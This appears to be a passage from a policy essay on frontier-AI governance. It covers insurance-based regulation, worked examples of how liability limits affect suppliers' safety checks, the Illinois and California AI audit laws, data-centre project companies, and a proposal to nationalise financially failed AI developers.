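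Trout has since qualified his case. Critics of "regulation by insurance" have found insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that insurance makes policyholders less careful unless the insurer's checks more than make up for it. He thinks such checks could achieve this for frontier AI, but probably not without government intervention. He now favours mandatory insurance for catastrophic risks only, a single specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own together, and a ban on any developer relying on an insurer it alone owns. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

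### How a liability limit affects a supplier's checks

Suppose a diversified provider would gain $20 billion from serving a developer that has a 5% chance of a disastrous failure. A failure would cost the provider $20 billion of other business and $10 billion in unpaid contracts. If the law didn't limit its liability, the provider would also have to pay victims $500 billion. For $1 billion, the provider can check the developer's safety work and have problems fixed, which lowers the chance of failure to 4%. The table gives the provider's expected profit in billions of dollars.

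| Limit on the provider's legal cost | Total loss after a failure | Expected profit without checks | Expected profit with checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 530 | −6.5 | −2.2 | Refuses |
| 100 | 130 | 13.5 | 13.8 | Serves and checks |
| 5 | 35 | 18.25 | 17.6 | Serves without checking |

With a $5 billion liability limit, the provider serves a developer it would otherwise have refused, and does so without checking it. Lowering the chance of failure by one percentage point is worth $5.3 billion to the provider without the limit, but only $0.35 billion with it. With these figures, any limit between $70 billion and $445 billion would lead the provider to both serve the developer and check it. A legislature would have trouble finding that range because it would not know how much the provider gains or how well the checks work.

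Trout's first scheme would put the provider in much the same position as in the bottom row, because he relies on insurers to do the checking. That could be an improvement if insurers do it well, but otherwise the scheme would remove a supplier's legal reason to be careful without replacing it. A legislature could instead offer the $5 billion limit only to providers that had done the checks. The provider in the example would then earn $17.6 billion with checks and lose $6.5 billion without them.

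### Audit laws and the White House accord

| Measure | Main terms | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year | Signed 6 July 2026, in force 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state will set criteria for approving AI verification organisations, but nobody has to hire one | Signed 9 September 2026, criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
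| California AB 1405 | The state will register AI auditors and bar unregistered ones from audits that the law covers | Became law 9 September 2026, register and ban due by 1 January 2029 |
| White House accord | Signatories promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 |

Illinois was the third state to pass an AI safety law, after California and New York, and the first to require audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage.

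The auditor must have full access to the relevant documents. The developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The ban on financial interests would seem to stop Amazon, an Anthropic shareholder, from auditing Anthropic. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with secrets removed. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size. The act gives victims no new right to sue.

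California's laws mostly regulate the auditors. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer can show the court a good report but gets no immunity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says registered auditors must stay independent of the companies they examine, and the public will be able to report misconduct. Illinois' first audits will come before California's register has to open, so the first auditors may have little official guidance.

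Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Google signed as a developer but also supplies cloud computing to Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were not among the six companies.

### Telling careful developers from careless ones

An Illinois audit would help a supplier only a little, because it checks whether a developer has met what NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) calls companies' "own standards". A developer that promised little could pass easily, while a more careful one would have to explain missing an ambitious target. The audit report must also assess the developer's internal controls, which could be more useful, but the published copy may leave out the details a supplier most wants.

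Suppose half of all developers are careful, with a 1% chance of failure, and half are careless, with a 5% chance. A provider that can't tell them apart would estimate any one developer's chance of failure at 3%. If 95% of the careful developers and 80% of the careless ones pass an audit, a pass lowers that estimate only to about 2.8%. If a stricter audit passed just 30% of the careless ones, a pass would lower it to about 2%.

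A provider that refuses a careless developer may prevent an accident, or at least give the developer a reason to improve. But without a useful audit, a provider that accepts at most a 2% risk will refuse careful developers as well. Established companies can negotiate, offer guarantees or build their own data centres. A small, cautious start-up may be unable to do any of these, and its potential customers could go to a less careful rival. The Illinois audit would not help the start-up, because it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If the start-up had the money, it could pay for a voluntary audit under California's system.

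No supplier is publicly known to have required an independent safety audit as a condition of service, though a private contract might. Microsoft's tests of Grok 4 come closest, but it could run them only because it was offering the finished model to its own customers.

Cloud providers could soon ask for audits at little cost, since the largest developers will have to commission them anyway. A contract could require the developer to show the provider the full report and fix any serious problem within a set time. But victims' lawyers could use a bad report against the provider, as they could with know-your-customer records.

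### Data-centre project companies

A supplier can also limit its losses by putting a data centre into a separate project company, which borrows the money, owns the building and collects the rent. If the loan has limited recourse, the lenders can claim the project company's assets, but they can claim the parent's other assets only under any guarantees the parent has given.

Suppose a campus costs $10 billion, with $2 billion from the parent and $8 billion from lenders. The developer that rents it goes bankrupt, and the campus sells for $5 billion. The lenders take the $5 billion and lose $3 billion, while the parent loses its $2 billion. If the parent had guaranteed the whole loan, it would have lost $5 billion and the lenders nothing.

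The lenders may be banks, bond funds, insurers or pension funds, so part of the loss from a failed AI developer could fall on people who have never invested in AI directly. These lenders have good reason to examine the developer's finances, but less reason to examine its models unless they think an accident would stop the rent payments.

Separation makes a supplier less cautious, just as a liability limit does. In the earlier example, the specialised provider would serve a developer with up to a 12% chance of failure. If a project company cut the provider's D from $40 billion to $15 billion, the provider would accept up to a 28% chance.

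Holding a data centre in a separate project company often gives incomplete protection. In October 2025, Meta announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% of the project company for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, and Meta would own 20%. But Meta also promised a capped payment if it left early and the campus had lost too much value. Oracle is the tenant in many such deals, so the project company shields the landlord's parent rather than Oracle.

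A project company also does little to protect a cloud provider's reputation, since a hospital harmed by a model that Amazon resold would blame Amazon regardless of which subsidiary owned the data center. Victims could still sue the parent company for its own negligence, such as ignoring a warning.

### Nationalising a failed developer

The US government might take over a large developer that ran out of money, as Schneier and Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026). They argue that frontier models cost a lot to train and lose their value within months, while open-source and Chinese rivals give away models that are nearly as good. Frontier developers might therefore never make a lasting profit, even though many people find their products useful.

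One plan for AI developers that fail financially would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The computing side would run like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no "golden parachute". The plan is not meant for developers that cause an accident, and Anthropic has not failed financially so far.

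Schneier and Sanders's essay does not discuss what the government would owe the developers' suppliers, which could be the most expensive part. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, plus what OpenAI is estimated to owe Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, total about $1.7 trillion. That is more than eight times the roughly $200 billion research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages.

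If the government honoured those contracts, D would almost disappear. Suppliers that expected this would worry less about whether a developer could pay and would build more data centres. Trout's 2025 paper calls the effect of an expected bailout "charity hazard". If the government instead let the developer go bankrupt and acquired only its models and research teams, Oracle could be left with empty buildings. Amazon would probably lose most of its stake in Anthropic either way, so it would still have a reason to want the company to survive.
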